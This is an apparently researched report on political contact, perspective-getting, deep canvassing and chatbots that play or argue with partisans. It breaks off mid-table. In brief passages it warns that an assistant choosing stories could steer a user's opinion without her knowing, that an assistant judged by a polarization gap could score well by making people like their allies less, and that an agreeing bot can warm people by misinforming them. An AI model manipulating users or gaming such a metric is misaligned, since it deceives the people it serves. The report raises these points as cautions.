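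Yet across Lowe's 41 experiments, in-person contact that met all four conditions was no more effective than contact in general. Even Norwegian soldiers who shared a room, a goal and a commanding officer for eight weeks changed their views of immigrants only slightly. The conditions may improve a given meeting but not be enough to change how someone sees a whole group.

### Seeing opponents online

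Social media lets people see what their opponents write without meeting them. In an experiment published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from opposing politicians, commentators and organizations. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. Fang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of a backlash.

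Lira Luttges and colleagues describe two more Twitter experiments with disappointing results. In one, researchers replaced people's feeds with ones that leaned the other way. The participants became more active but did not report understanding the other side any better. In the other, people who received recommendations to follow accounts from the other side became less willing to talk with an opponent. But in a Facebook experiment by Levy, which Fang and colleagues also cite, seeing news from the other side reduced people's hostility without changing their opinions.

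Part of the problem is probably that politicians and commentators write political posts mostly for their own supporters. An insult that delights those supporters may be the only thing an opponent remembers. Readers also learn little about ordinary voters from such posts. Santoro and Broockman found that people who had warmed to the other party's voters did not feel reliably warmer toward its politicians.

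A reader can't easily ask questions either. Suppose Marta follows a senator who calls the carbon tax theft. His post confirms what she expected of him but doesn't show whether he accepts climate science or what would change his mind. She also has no reason to be polite to him. Mere exposure can also do harm offline. Paluck and colleagues cite an experiment at American commuter train stations in which prejudice increased among non-Hispanic people who encountered Spanish speakers but did not interact with them.

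### Why people avoid the conversation

Few people seek out political opponents to talk to. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave participants a choice between three minutes with a real opponent and reflection on death. In another version, they varied the length of the reflection and found that, on average, participants considered almost ten minutes of it as unappealing as three minutes with an opponent. The researchers also cite smartphone location data showing that Thanksgiving dinners between people from different political parties ended earlier than same-party dinners.

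One reason people avoid talking politics with opponents is that they expect hostility. In Brazil, Blattner and Rasocha offered participants bonuses for accurate predictions, and 63% predicted that a political conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with someone on their own side. The average participant wanted R$45 (about $8.40) to talk politics with an opponent for half an hour, twice as much as they wanted for talking with an ally.

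The conversations went much better than predicted. Participants rated their partner's respectfulness 53 percentage points above the predictions, and 81% were at least somewhat interested in meeting the same person again. The most hostile participants had somewhat worse conversations, but they had expected far worse, and their hostility fell more than twice as much as that of the less hostile half. Programs that rely on volunteers may therefore miss the people who would benefit most.

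These figures may exaggerate how much people misjudge political arguments in general. Strangers on a paid, recorded video call have more reason to behave well than relatives at a family dinner. The researchers also assigned conversations only to people who were willing to have one for R$104, which excluded about a fifth of participants.

In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy-relevant facts over video. Participants expected a conversation with an opponent to be less pleasant and less informative than one with an ally. They enjoyed the two equally, according to CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, but learned slightly less from opponents, as they had expected.

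### Warmer, but better informed?

Participants in that experiment had more to learn from opponents than from allies, because opponents knew different things, but they found it harder to get information from opponents. CIVICA attributes this to partisans' skepticism. The conversations still reduced affective polarization, and the effect lasted at least three months, so people can come to like their opponents more without learning all they could from them.

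However, the experiment tested knowledge of policy, and people can learn a good deal about an opponent while distrusting the opponent's facts. The Brazilian participants said they had learned more than they expected about their partner's positions and reasons, but this is felt understanding, and it concerns one partner. A perfect-day conversation is even less likely to produce accurate understanding of a political view. If Marta spends 12 minutes discussing beaches and breakfast with an opponent of the carbon tax, she may like the tax's opponents more but still not know why they oppose it.

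The evidence that contact makes political opponents feel warmer toward each other is much stronger than the evidence that it helps them understand each other's views accurately. To feel warmer, opponents need a civil exchange in which each can respond to the other, and it helps if they have equal standing and some chance of finding agreement. They also have to discuss the disagreement itself, preferably one policy at a time, if they are to understand each other's views.

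People may become somewhat warmer toward political opponents without talking to one. Blattner and Rasocha showed another group of Brazilians a short video in which people who had already talked with an opponent described the experience, along with corrections of common misperceptions about the other side. In the short run, this combination reduced hostility about as much as the conversation did. The experiment can't separate the effects of the testimonials and the corrections, but Dias and colleagues found that corrections alone had no consistent effect on animosity, so the testimonials may have mattered more.

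## What does hearing an opponent's story add?

If Marta wants to know why a man who drives 60 miles to work opposes her carbon tax, she can imagine his point of view and guess, or she can ask him and listen to his story. Psychologists call the first perspective-taking and the second perspective-getting. The evidence that perspective-taking helps people understand others more accurately is poor, although politicians and self-help books often recommend it.

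### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested the usual advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. The researchers described one of their tests to each of 336 people, and 68% predicted that participants who followed the advice would be more accurate.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged which emotion a stranger's face or posture expressed, whether a smile was fake, or whether someone was lying. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no special instructions. Those who imagined took longer and found the task harder, but they were slightly less accurate (*d* = −0.26). In the next nine experiments, participants judged people they knew or had just met, predicting, for example, a romantic partner's opinions or a stranger's taste in jokes. Imagining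 didn't help either. Across all 25 experiments, its average effect on accuracy was −0.23, though the effect varied from test to test, and the researchers found no clear reason why imagining should reduce accuracy.

Imagining being someone else did make people less self-centered. In one task, participants knew that someone had moved a girl's violin while she was out of the room. Those who imagined being her were less likely to assume she would look in the new place. But setting your own view aside helps only if you have something better to replace it with. Epley writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* that careful thought about a perspective you have already misjudged "will only magnify the mistake's consequences."

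None of the experiments asked about political opponents, and imagining might work better with them. Eyal and colleagues point out that when two people are known to disagree, anyone who stops assuming that the other person agrees with them will score better, even without learning anything new. But partisans tend to make the opposite error of exaggerating how much their opponents disagree with them. If Marta already assumes that the tax's opponents deny climate change, the opponent she imagines will deny it too, however vividly she imagines him.

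The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner. In 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The researchers then separated the couples, and the predictors who had asked had to turn what they had heard into exact ratings.

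Predictors who chose their own method got 4.9 of the 20 ratings exactly right, those who imagined got 4.0, and those who asked about every statement got 8.6. Asking naturally helped, because it gave predictors the answers, but surprisingly they didn't notice the advantage. All the groups were about equally confident, and on average they thought they had got between 12 and 15 right. Even among people who lived together, feeling that they understood each other was again a poor guide to accuracy.

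Predictors who could ask about only half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements were chosen to be unrelated, so a political answer might reveal more about a person's other views. Still, Marta shouldn't expect one question about fuel prices to tell her what the man thinks of climate science. Predictors who had asked about every statement also reported opinions somewhat closer to their partner's than the control group did, which suggests that asking had influenced them.

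People seem to undervalue this kind of direct evidence in general. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants guessed how a stranger had reacted to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures. According to Eyal and colleagues' description of the research, looking at the pictures worked much better, but people underestimated its value. Similarly, Marta would probably learn more from the man's fuel receipts than from his expression when she mentions the tax.

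### Ten minutes at the door

Political campaigns have made a method out of exchanged stories. In deep canvassing, campaigners visit or telephone voters and have a conversation of about ten minutes or more, with stories from both sides and no criticism of the voter. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a version about immigrants without legal status, which goes roughly like this:

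1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's opinion on a policy, and asks what the voter sees on each side of the issue.
2. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's experience with immigrants.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it.
4. With further questions, the canvasser lets the voter work out what the stories imply for the policy. If the voter says something hostile, the canvasser stays curious and doesn't object.
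5. The canvasser responds to common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
6. Finally, the canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Giving in to an argument means admitting that you were wrong, and perhaps that a stranger at the door can push you around. A story is harder to argue with than a claim, and voters feel less need to defend themselves to a listener who doesn't judge them.

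Their first trial took place in Miami in 2015. The county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and two LGBT organizations, fearing a backlash, sent volunteers and staff to talk to voters. Broockman and Kalla (2016) report the results in *Durably reducing transphobia*. The two had earlier tried to repeat a 2014 study of canvassing on gay marriage and found the problems that led to its retraction (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

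The researchers first invited 68,378 registered voters to a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling, and 56 canvassers reached 501 of them. The recycling visits showed which people in the control group would come to the door, so the researchers could compare them with those who came to the door in the other group. Because the surveys seemed unrelated to the visits, participants had less reason to give answers that would please the canvassers.

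In the first follow-up survey, sent three days later, people who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 degrees warmer toward them on the feeling thermometer. The effect of the ten-minute conversation was larger than the 8.5-degree rise in Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012, though the comparison is between different groups and only on this scale. Both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting, and canvassers who weren't transgender were effective too. Some of the effect remained three months later.

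Support for the law did not change at first. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, a word that the canvassers had explained to everyone else. Once a later survey defined it for everybody, those who had discussed transgender people supported the law more than the recycling group did, by about a third of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. The conversation had also included a video with arguments on both sides and a question about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, so the trial couldn't show that stories caused the change.

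### Taking the stories out

Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places, come closer to doing so. The first, on immigration, ran during the 2018 election campaign in Tennessee and two California counties. Some voters had the full conversation, some had the same conversation without the stories, and a control group had a brief chat about an unrelated subject. The second, in four other cities, was again about attitudes toward transgender people. In one version, canvassers and voters exchanged stories and watched a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom until other customers stepped in. In the other, canvassers only showed and discussed the video. In the third experiment, canvassers and voters exchanged stories by telephone.

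The table compares effects on prejudice and policy views combined, averaged over all the follow-up surveys. The averages include people who answered the door or phone but refused to talk.

| Conversation | Average length | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Miami: transgender people, own stories and video | about 10 minutes | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, without stories | 5 minutes | 0.02 (not significant) |
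| Transgender people, own stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, own stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

Arguments alone had almost no effect. In the survey a week after the immigration conversations, people who had exchanged stories supported policies that favor immigrants more (*d* = 0.11) and were less prejudiced (*d* = 0.07) than the control group. The conversations with stories also lasted twice as long, so extra time with a friendly visitor might explain some of the difference. The second experiment makes that less likely, because the shorter version with only the video worked about as well as the longer one. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference between the two versions.

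These effects are small, though few ten-minute conversations with strangers change anyone's politics. In the immigration experiment, people in the control group strongly supported 29% of the policies in the survey, and those who had exchanged stories strongly supported 33%. The effects in the second experiment were about half the size of those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had expected this because the organizations had less experience with long conversations.

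Canvassers who weren't immigrants also changed people's views of immigrants, so voters didn't have to meet a member of the group, though they apparently did have to hear about one. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, distinguish three things a canvasser might ask a voter to do. In perspective-getting, the voter hears a story about a member of the group. In vicarious perspective-giving, the voter tells a story about a member they know. In analogic perspective-taking, the voter recalls a similar experience of their own, such as being judged for being different.

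Earlier trials had mixed the three together. In three field studies, Kalla and Broockman left out the prompts for the voter's own stories and found that the conversations worked just as well. They credit perspective-getting because conversations that used it alone still reduced prejudice, and a survey experiment supported this. This shows that voters don't need to tell their own stories, though telling one may still help. *Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations*, an online experiment about a teachers' union, also found that people who only heard a story responded much like people who also told one. The exercise improved attitudes toward the union but could also increase support for some anti-union politics.

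### The canvassers changed too

The voter's political opponent in these conversations is the canvasser, not the immigrants or transgender people they discuss. The canvasser wants a policy that the voter often rejects, and spends much of the conversation listening to the voter's reasons and experiences, which is perspective-getting by the canvasser.

The same two researchers therefore surveyed canvassers in three American campaigns before their training and after their last conversations. Two campaigns, with 23 canvassers each, were about immigration. The third, with 104 canvassers, tried to persuade Republican-leaning voters to choose Joe Biden over Donald Trump in 2020. Nearly all the canvassers were liberal, and most had worked or volunteered for a campaign before, so they were committed partisans, whom contact programs often fail to attract.

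The canvassers' average rating of Trump voters rose by 4.5 degrees from a very low 17.9, and of Republican voters by 3.8 from 30.6. Their ratings of their own side and of politicians did not change noticeably, so they hadn't simply warmed to everyone. Their affective polarization fell by 4 degrees, even though they were trying to win.

When the researchers asked the Biden canvassers what had surprised them most, 26% of the answers were about an emotional connection with voters, and 12% were about voters on the other side being more varied than the canvassers had thought. The second finding is especially relevant to accurate understanding, because people commonly think their opponents are all alike. But it is self-reported, and nobody tested whether the canvassers could now predict Republicans' views. About 7% of the answers were about bad experiences, which may have confirmed the canvassers'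 stereotypes.

Because the study had no control group, something else could have softened the canvassers' feelings during those weeks, although the approaching presidential election is unlikely to have done so. More than a third of the Biden canvassers who took the first survey never completed the second, and those who had enjoyed the work may have been more likely to answer. The finding is encouraging mainly because it was similar in three campaigns at different times. The change also came after many conversations, an average of 23 for each Biden canvasser.

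### Does good listening persuade?

Deep canvassers learn to listen without judging, and many people assume that this makes voters open to persuasion. Santoro and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested that assumption with 1,485 Americans, who each talked about immigration by video for about ten minutes with a professional canvasser. The researchers randomly assigned the canvasser in each conversation to tell a story about an undocumented immigrant, to listen attentively and without judgment, to do both, or to do neither.

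The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's statement on the study, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, suggests that what people say may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

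Listening is still useful despite this result. The participants had agreed to a video call, but a voter on a doorstep can shut the door on a canvasser who isn't paying attention. Thinking better of the canvasser also matters if the aim is for opponents to get along. And the canvassers in the Biden campaign had to listen to Republicans to hear their stories. Listening seems to improve the listener's understanding more than it helps persuade the speaker.

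### Persuasion is not understanding

Organizers developed deep canvassing to win support for a cause. They choose stories that help the cause, and a trial counts as a success when voters move toward the canvasser's position. The published results show less prejudice and different policy views. They don't show whether voters could more accurately describe what immigrants or transgender people believe, let alone the case for a policy the voters oppose.

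In Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples, by contrast, success meant a correct prediction. Although both lines of research use the term perspective-getting, *Hearts and Minds* suggests that hearing stories mostly makes people kinder rather than better informed. In that study of nearly 15,000 Americans, Adida and colleagues found that perspective-getting increased people's warmth toward refugees and changed their policy preferences and behavior. Correct information improved only their factual beliefs. People who received both got both benefits, but neither treatment increased the other's effect.

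A true story can also mislead. Suppose a campaign for the carbon tax tells Marta about a family that lost its house in a flood, and a campaign against it tells her about a nurse who can't afford to drive to work. Each story might move her toward its teller's side, whether there are ten people in that situation or ten million. An assistant that chose the story would have the same power over her opinion, and she would have no way of knowing what it had left out.

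Even so, a story can help someone understand an objection in a way that a list may not. Marta might read "cost to rural drivers" fourth on a list of objections to the tax and not understand why it would decide anyone's vote. The nurse's account of which shifts she would have to give up shows how the objection feels to someone who holds it and why it matters more to her than the climate. Marta would still need survey data to know how many opponents share that reason.

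### What can an assistant take from this?

An assistant can easily ask a canvasser's questions without scolding Marta. It can ask what she thinks, what she sees on the other side, and where she got her idea of the tax's opponents. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a chatbot lead such a conversation, and participants were slightly less prejudiced right afterward than people who had talked with one about smartphones (*d* = −0.12).

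An assistant can also pass on real testimony. The video in Kalla and Broockman's second experiment worked even though neither the canvasser nor the voter knew the woman in it. An assistant could show Marta what an opponent of the tax said, with that person's permission and a link to the full statement. Better still, it could show her statements from several opponents with different reasons, chosen to match survey findings.

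But an assistant has no personal experiences to describe. If it tells a first-person story about its long drive to work, the story is fiction. Marta can ask it questions, as the couples asked each other, but the partners in that experiment knew the answers. Making up an opponent's reply is closer to perspective-taking than to asking a real opponent, and the assistant's guess could be wrong in the same ways as Marta's. She may find it more convincing than her own guess just because it seems to come from someone else.

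## Can an AI speak for the other side?

An assistant can describe the carbon tax's opponents to Marta, or it can play one of them and let her ask questions. Lira Luttges and colleagues call a conversation with such a character "synthetic contact." In July 2026 they published five studies, with 3,960 American partisans in total, on whether it can have some of the effects of a real meeting.

People are at least willing to have the conversation. The first study compared three minutes of talking about immigration with an adjustable period of reflecting on death. Half of its 608 participants would talk to a live person from the other party, and half to a chatbot. On average, talking to the person was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflecting on death, and talking to the chatbot was as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes.

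By those averages, the chatbot cuts people's aversion almost in half, but the medians were 3.38 minutes for the human and 3.00 for the chatbot, so the typical participant disliked the two about equally. The averages differ more because a minority would accept a very long reflection to avoid a human opponent. A chatbot may be most useful for those people, since they are the least likely to sign up for a meeting. However, the study had no condition with a live person from the participant's own party, so part of the aversion may be to chatting with any stranger.

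### Learning from an inaccurate guide

In the second study, 500 partisans estimated the other party's answers to the six questions about green consumption. They then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that played a typical member of that party, and estimated again. Democrats' average error fell from 1.68 points on the five-point scale to about 1.05, and Republicans' fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

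The bots misrepresented both parties, though. The researchers asked each bot the same questions and compared its answers with those of real party members. Higher numbers mean more concern for the environment.

| Party | Other party's average guess | Bot's answers | Members' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2.16 | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| Democrats | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.15 |

Both bots were a little over half a standard deviation more extreme than the people they represented. Even so, the Republican bot was much closer to the truth than the average Democrat, whose guess was 1.57 points too low. If a Democrat who starts at 2.16 moves halfway toward the bot, her guess rises to 2.62 and her error falls to 1.11. Adopting the bot's answers completely would reduce her error further, because they lie between her guess and the truth.

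The same bot would mislead a Democrat who already had a good idea of what Republicans think. If her estimate starts at 3.60, it is only 0.13 too low. Moving halfway toward the bot's answer lowers her estimate to 3.34, which triples her error.

The average Republican's guess, 3.96, was too low and the Democratic bot's answers were too high, so the bot's effect on him depends on how much he trusts it. Moving a third of the way toward the bot's answers brings him almost exactly to the true figure, but adopting them completely leaves him 0.43 too high, more than twice as far off as when he started. Republicans still improved on average because their individual guesses varied widely around 3.96, and most were further from the true figure than the average guess was.

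Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. That seems right, but an assistant can't know how wrong a learner is unless it first asks the learner to guess what the other side thinks and has survey data to check the guess against. With that data, it can also correct the bot that speaks for the other side.

The researchers acknowledge that the gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in warmth, because this study had no control group. Some people may have improved just by thinking about the question twice, or by guessing that being asked again meant their first answer was wrong. The questions were also about each party's average, and a conversation with one "typical" Republican can't show a user how much Republicans differ from one another.

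### Warmer feelings and a real choice

Participants in the second study rated the other party 4.3 degrees warmer on average after the conversation, although only about half of them warmed at all. That study had no control groups, unlike the third, which found the 12-degree difference between talking to the Republican bot and chatting about cats and dogs. In the third study, Democrats who played Space Invaders felt almost exactly as cool toward Republicans as those who discussed pets, so neither chatting with a machine nor ten minutes of distraction explains the difference.

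Other explanations remain. Participants who talked with the Republican bot had to pose as nonpartisan policy researchers, a role that might make anyone more open-minded. The cats-and-dogs bot had instructions to look for points to argue about. No group simply read what Republicans think about the environment, so the study can't show whether it mattered that the bot played a Republican.

The researchers suspect that the political bots' effect came mostly from the information they gave. They had another model score all 4,012 conversations in their studies from 1 to 5, and the political bots averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs bot. That comparison is weak evidence, because the scoring rules gave a 1 to any bot that represented no social group. The third study offers stronger evidence. The cats-and-dogs bot scored slightly higher than the Republican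 bot on empathy and about as high on friendliness, so a pleasant manner can't explain why the Republican bot had more effect.

The scores also give reason to doubt the bots' accuracy. In the second study, only 1.5% of their messages confirmed a stereotype of the party they represented. Some Republicans do fit the stereotype, so an accurate Republican bot would sometimes fit it too. The Republican bot may have been too hostile to green products when it filled in a questionnaire and too agreeable when it talked to a Democrat.

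The fourth study tested whether talking with an opposing bot makes people more willing to talk with a real opponent. Its 1,069 participants, from both parties, spent five minutes with either an opposing bot, this time on immigration, or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking with a real opponent and reflecting on death. The conversation was the choice of 67% of those who had talked with the opposing bot, compared with 61% of those who had talked with the cats-and-dogs bot. The effect is modest, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 40.

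For this study, the researchers had rewritten the prompt to instruct the model to be warm and self-deprecating, start with stories, admit where its own side gets things wrong, mention shared values and not pretend to be human. Real partisans are seldom so gracious, so a user who agrees to meet one after five minutes with this bot may be disappointed. The fifth study used the same prompt with 1,104 Democrats and found an immediate gain of almost 10 degrees in warmth, most of which was gone a week later.

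### An opponent who agrees, an ally who doesn't

Someone who warms to a Republican chatbot may be responding to its party or to finding that they agree with it more than they expected. Kim and colleagues varied party and agreement separately in an experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans, published in June 2026. Participants picked an issue, wrote down their position, and then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke for either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their position.

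The table compares three versions with the fourth, in which an ally agreed. That is the kind of political conversation people have most often. The figures are points on the 0-to-100 thermometer.

| Chatbot | Warmth toward other party | Warmth toward own party | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | +4.3 | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Opponent who disagrees | +2.3 | −0.7 (not significant) | −3.0 |
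| Ally who disagrees | +0.9 (not significant) | −2.3 | −3.1 |

Talking with an opponent who disagreed increased participants' warmth, but this effect disappeared when the researchers included only those who had noticed the disagreement. The prompt required the opponent to be civil, and some participants evidently mistook polite disagreement for agreement.

An ally who disagreed with participants narrowed the gap between their feelings toward the two parties by making them cooler toward their own. They started out rating their own party at about 74 degrees and the other at 27, and a drop in the first rating narrows the gap just as a rise in the second does. Suppose Marta talks with a chatbot environmentalist who opposes the carbon tax and would rather ban coal. She may end up feeling less at home among environmentalists and no warmer toward the tax's opponents, but by the standard measure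 she would be less polarized.

This isn't necessarily a bad result. Participants who talked with a disagreeing ally also came to see their own party as about 5 points (on a 100-point scale) further from them on the issue. That may have made them more accurate, since Dias and colleagues found that people underestimate the variety of views in their own party as well as in the other. But if a company judged its assistant only by the size of the gap, the assistant could score well by making people like their political allies less.

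The cooling was clear among Democrats but not among Republicans. Its cause is also uncertain, because the disagreeing bots differed from the agreeing ones in more than their opinion. Only the disagreeing bots' prompt included a passage about how people misjudge both parties, with an instruction to correct the mistake.

The opposing-party bot that agreed with participants poses a bigger problem for accurate understanding. Participants who talked with it came to see the other party as 11 points closer to their own position, but Kim and colleagues had no survey data to show whether that was true. The bot had to agree with whatever the participant had written and to open by presenting its view as that of "many" members of its party. If hardly any Republicans share a Democrat's position, a Republican bot that endorses it makes her feel warmer toward Republicans by misinforming her about them.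 Participants seem to have been suspicious, since they rated both the agreeing opponent bot and the disagreeing ally bot as poor representatives of their parties. They also trusted AI less afterward than did participants whose ally bot had agreed with them.

Participants didn't change their positions on the issue, so warmth can increase without persuasion. Nearly all the effects had faded a month later. Kim and colleagues present the chatbots as a tool for studying political conversation and don't propose them as a substitute for it.

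### How accurate are simulated partisans?

Current models estimate a group's opinions better than most people would, but not as well as a decent poll. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and asked how many randomly chosen people you would have to survey to match each model's accuracy. They calculate this number as *r = V/G*, where *V* measures how much individual answers vary and *G* is the model's average squared error.

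For political and demographic groups in American polls from autumn 2026, the best model estimated a group's views as accurately as a survey of 27 respondents would. Using the national result as the estimate for the group was as accurate as a survey of 15. When the researchers gave the model the national result and asked it to estimate the group's, its estimate was as accurate as a survey of 163.

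In Marta's invented survey, 30% of the tax's opponents deny climate change. An estimate from a sample of 27 opponents would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and one from a sample of 163 by about 4. Marta's first guess of 70% was off by 40 points, so even the unaided model would probably have helped her.

Averages like these hide some large errors. On older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and a user can't tell which questions those are. Checking one model against another doesn't help much, because when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Simulating sixteen individual people was not consistently better than asking the model for percentages.

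A model can get a population's overall percentages about right and still simulate unrealistic individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as particular respondents, then measured how much of the variation in answers each respondent's politics explained, from 0% (none) to 100% (all). Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but explained 60% to 69% among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for simulated ones. The more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

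Simulated conservatives therefore agree with one another far more than real conservatives do. If Marta talked to five simulated opponents of the tax, she might hear the same opinion five times and conclude that her stereotype was correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving each character more detail helps. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), characters with a full set of political traits attributed every virtue to their own party and every vice to the other. Every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing some of the traits made the characters less extreme, but also less polarized than real voters. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) also warns that more information about a user can lead a model to exaggerate.

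Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had more success with life stories. They generated long interviews in which a fictional person talks about their upbringing, work and beliefs, and then had a model answer surveys as that person. The model's answers about the person's own party and the other one were up to 87% closer to those of real partisans than answers produced by earlier methods. A life story may work better than a list of political traits because it gives the model information beyond the person's politics.

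Kang and colleagues also ask whether a model answers as a member of a group would, or as outsiders imagine a member would. They cite Wang and colleagues, who found that models given only a demographic label tend to echo how outsiders talk about the group. If that holds for political parties, a model told only to be a Republican may give Democrats a polished version of the stereotype they already have of Republicans.

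The errors may be larger for one party than the other. Pew Research Center, which has experimented with simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reports, says that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. By contrast, the bots in the study of green consumption exaggerated both parties about equally. The errors can also vary by model. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), some models simulated Democrats and Republicans who associated with their own party more than real ones do, while others mainly underestimated how many Republicans people know.

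### A character, a poll or a real person?

An assistant could show Marta what the tax's opponents think by playing one, giving her survey results, or showing her what real opponents have said. None of these experiments compared the three methods directly, so the choice depends on what each can offer.

Survey results are the most accurate source, and only they can show how many opponents hold each view. Even an old poll is useful. Bang and colleagues found that the previous result for the same question, usually about two weeks old, was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, while models without any poll results were as informative as a sample of 18 to 86. But percentages don't show why a view matters to anyone. Correcting people's beliefs about the other party also had no consistent effect on animosity in experiments by Dias and colleagues.

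Testimony from real people can explain why they hold their views. It may also make others feel warmer toward them, judging by the Brazilian experiment that combined testimonials with corrections, but Marta can't ask a recording questions.

A user can question a simulated opponent for as long as she likes. If they disagree about a carbon tax, she could ask whether he would accept it if the government returned the money, and what he would do about the climate instead. This is the best argument for simulating an opponent, but it is also when the AI's answers are least reliable, because it has to invent them for any questions that surveys haven't covered.

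Survey data could make a character more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect bots matched to real survey results to do better than theirs, though they haven't tested any. A single bot matched to the average would still hide how much opponents differ. An assistant could instead offer ten characters, three of whom deny climate change if 30% of real opponents do, and tell Marta which of their answers come from a survey. But with that data, the assistant could also tell her the results in its own voice, quote a few real opponents, and answer "no survey covers that" when none does. The characters would have to add enough interest or warmth to justify their made-up answers, and no study has measured whether they do.

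### Speaking for people who never agreed to it

A simulated Republican speaks for millions of people who never chose it, mostly don't know it exists and can't correct it. Someone who opposes the carbon tax could reasonably resent a technology company's model telling Marta what "we" think, particularly if the model portrays people like him less accurately. He can vote against an elected representative who misstates his views, but he can't vote against the bot. Pew Research Center expects AI to get better at imitating people's answers to polls, but insists that "a core philosophical point of polling is that we ask real people".

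People often describe groups without permission. Journalists, historians and pollsters couldn't work otherwise, and an assistant that summarizes a survey of Republicans is doing nothing new. But a bot that says "I" presents its answers with a group member's authority, including the ones it makes up. Novelists also write as "I", but their readers know the character is fiction, while Marta would be using the bot to find out what is true.

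Labeling the model as a bot helps with part of this. The rewritten prompt in the later synthetic contact studies described the model as "a bot representing the views of" a party's supporter, so users were less likely to mistake it for a person, but they could still mistake its views for the party's. This risk is greater for groups that rarely appear in a model's training data, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns especially against replacing surveys of such groups with simulations.

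A developer can't get the consent of everyone who opposes a carbon tax, but could show the bot's answers to a varied sample of opponents and ask whether they recognize their own reasons. The opponents would judge the answers much as the raters did in the ideological Turing test. If many said no, the developer would have a strong reason to stop the bot from speaking as one of them.

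## Should an AI argue, listen, or have the user argue?

A chatbot can tell Marta about the carbon tax's opponents without playing one. It can argue against her as an AI, ask questions and let her do most of the talking, or have her make a case herself. Researchers have tried all three, mostly to make people less polarized. Their experiments show a good deal about how each method affects opinions and feelings, but much less about how it affects understanding.

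### The same arguments in two tones

Conversational receptiveness is wording that shows openness to the other person's view. A receptive speaker hedges, acknowledges what the other person has said and avoids flat contradiction. To object to a climate tax, such a speaker might say "I see why the climate worries you, though the tax might cost rural drivers more" rather than "You're wrong, because the tax punishes rural drivers."

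*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel) tested whether the difference matters when the speaker is a chatbot. In two experiments in early 2025, a total of 1,035 Americans rated their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They wrote a few sentences about the issue on which their position was most extreme, then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot that argued against them. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and participants knew it was an AI.

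The researchers used the system prompt to tell the AI either to use receptive wording, to avoid it, or to combine it with active listening, which here mainly meant asking questions at the end of each message. A control group chatted pleasantly about firefighters with a bot.

Participants rated their warmth toward a person who disagreed with them on the issue, and how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic such a person would be. The table gives effect sizes (*d*), where a positive number means the bot named first did better. The results for the bot that didn't ask questions come from the first experiment only.

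| Comparison | Less extreme position | Warmth toward opponents | Better view of their character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive with questions vs. firefighters | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
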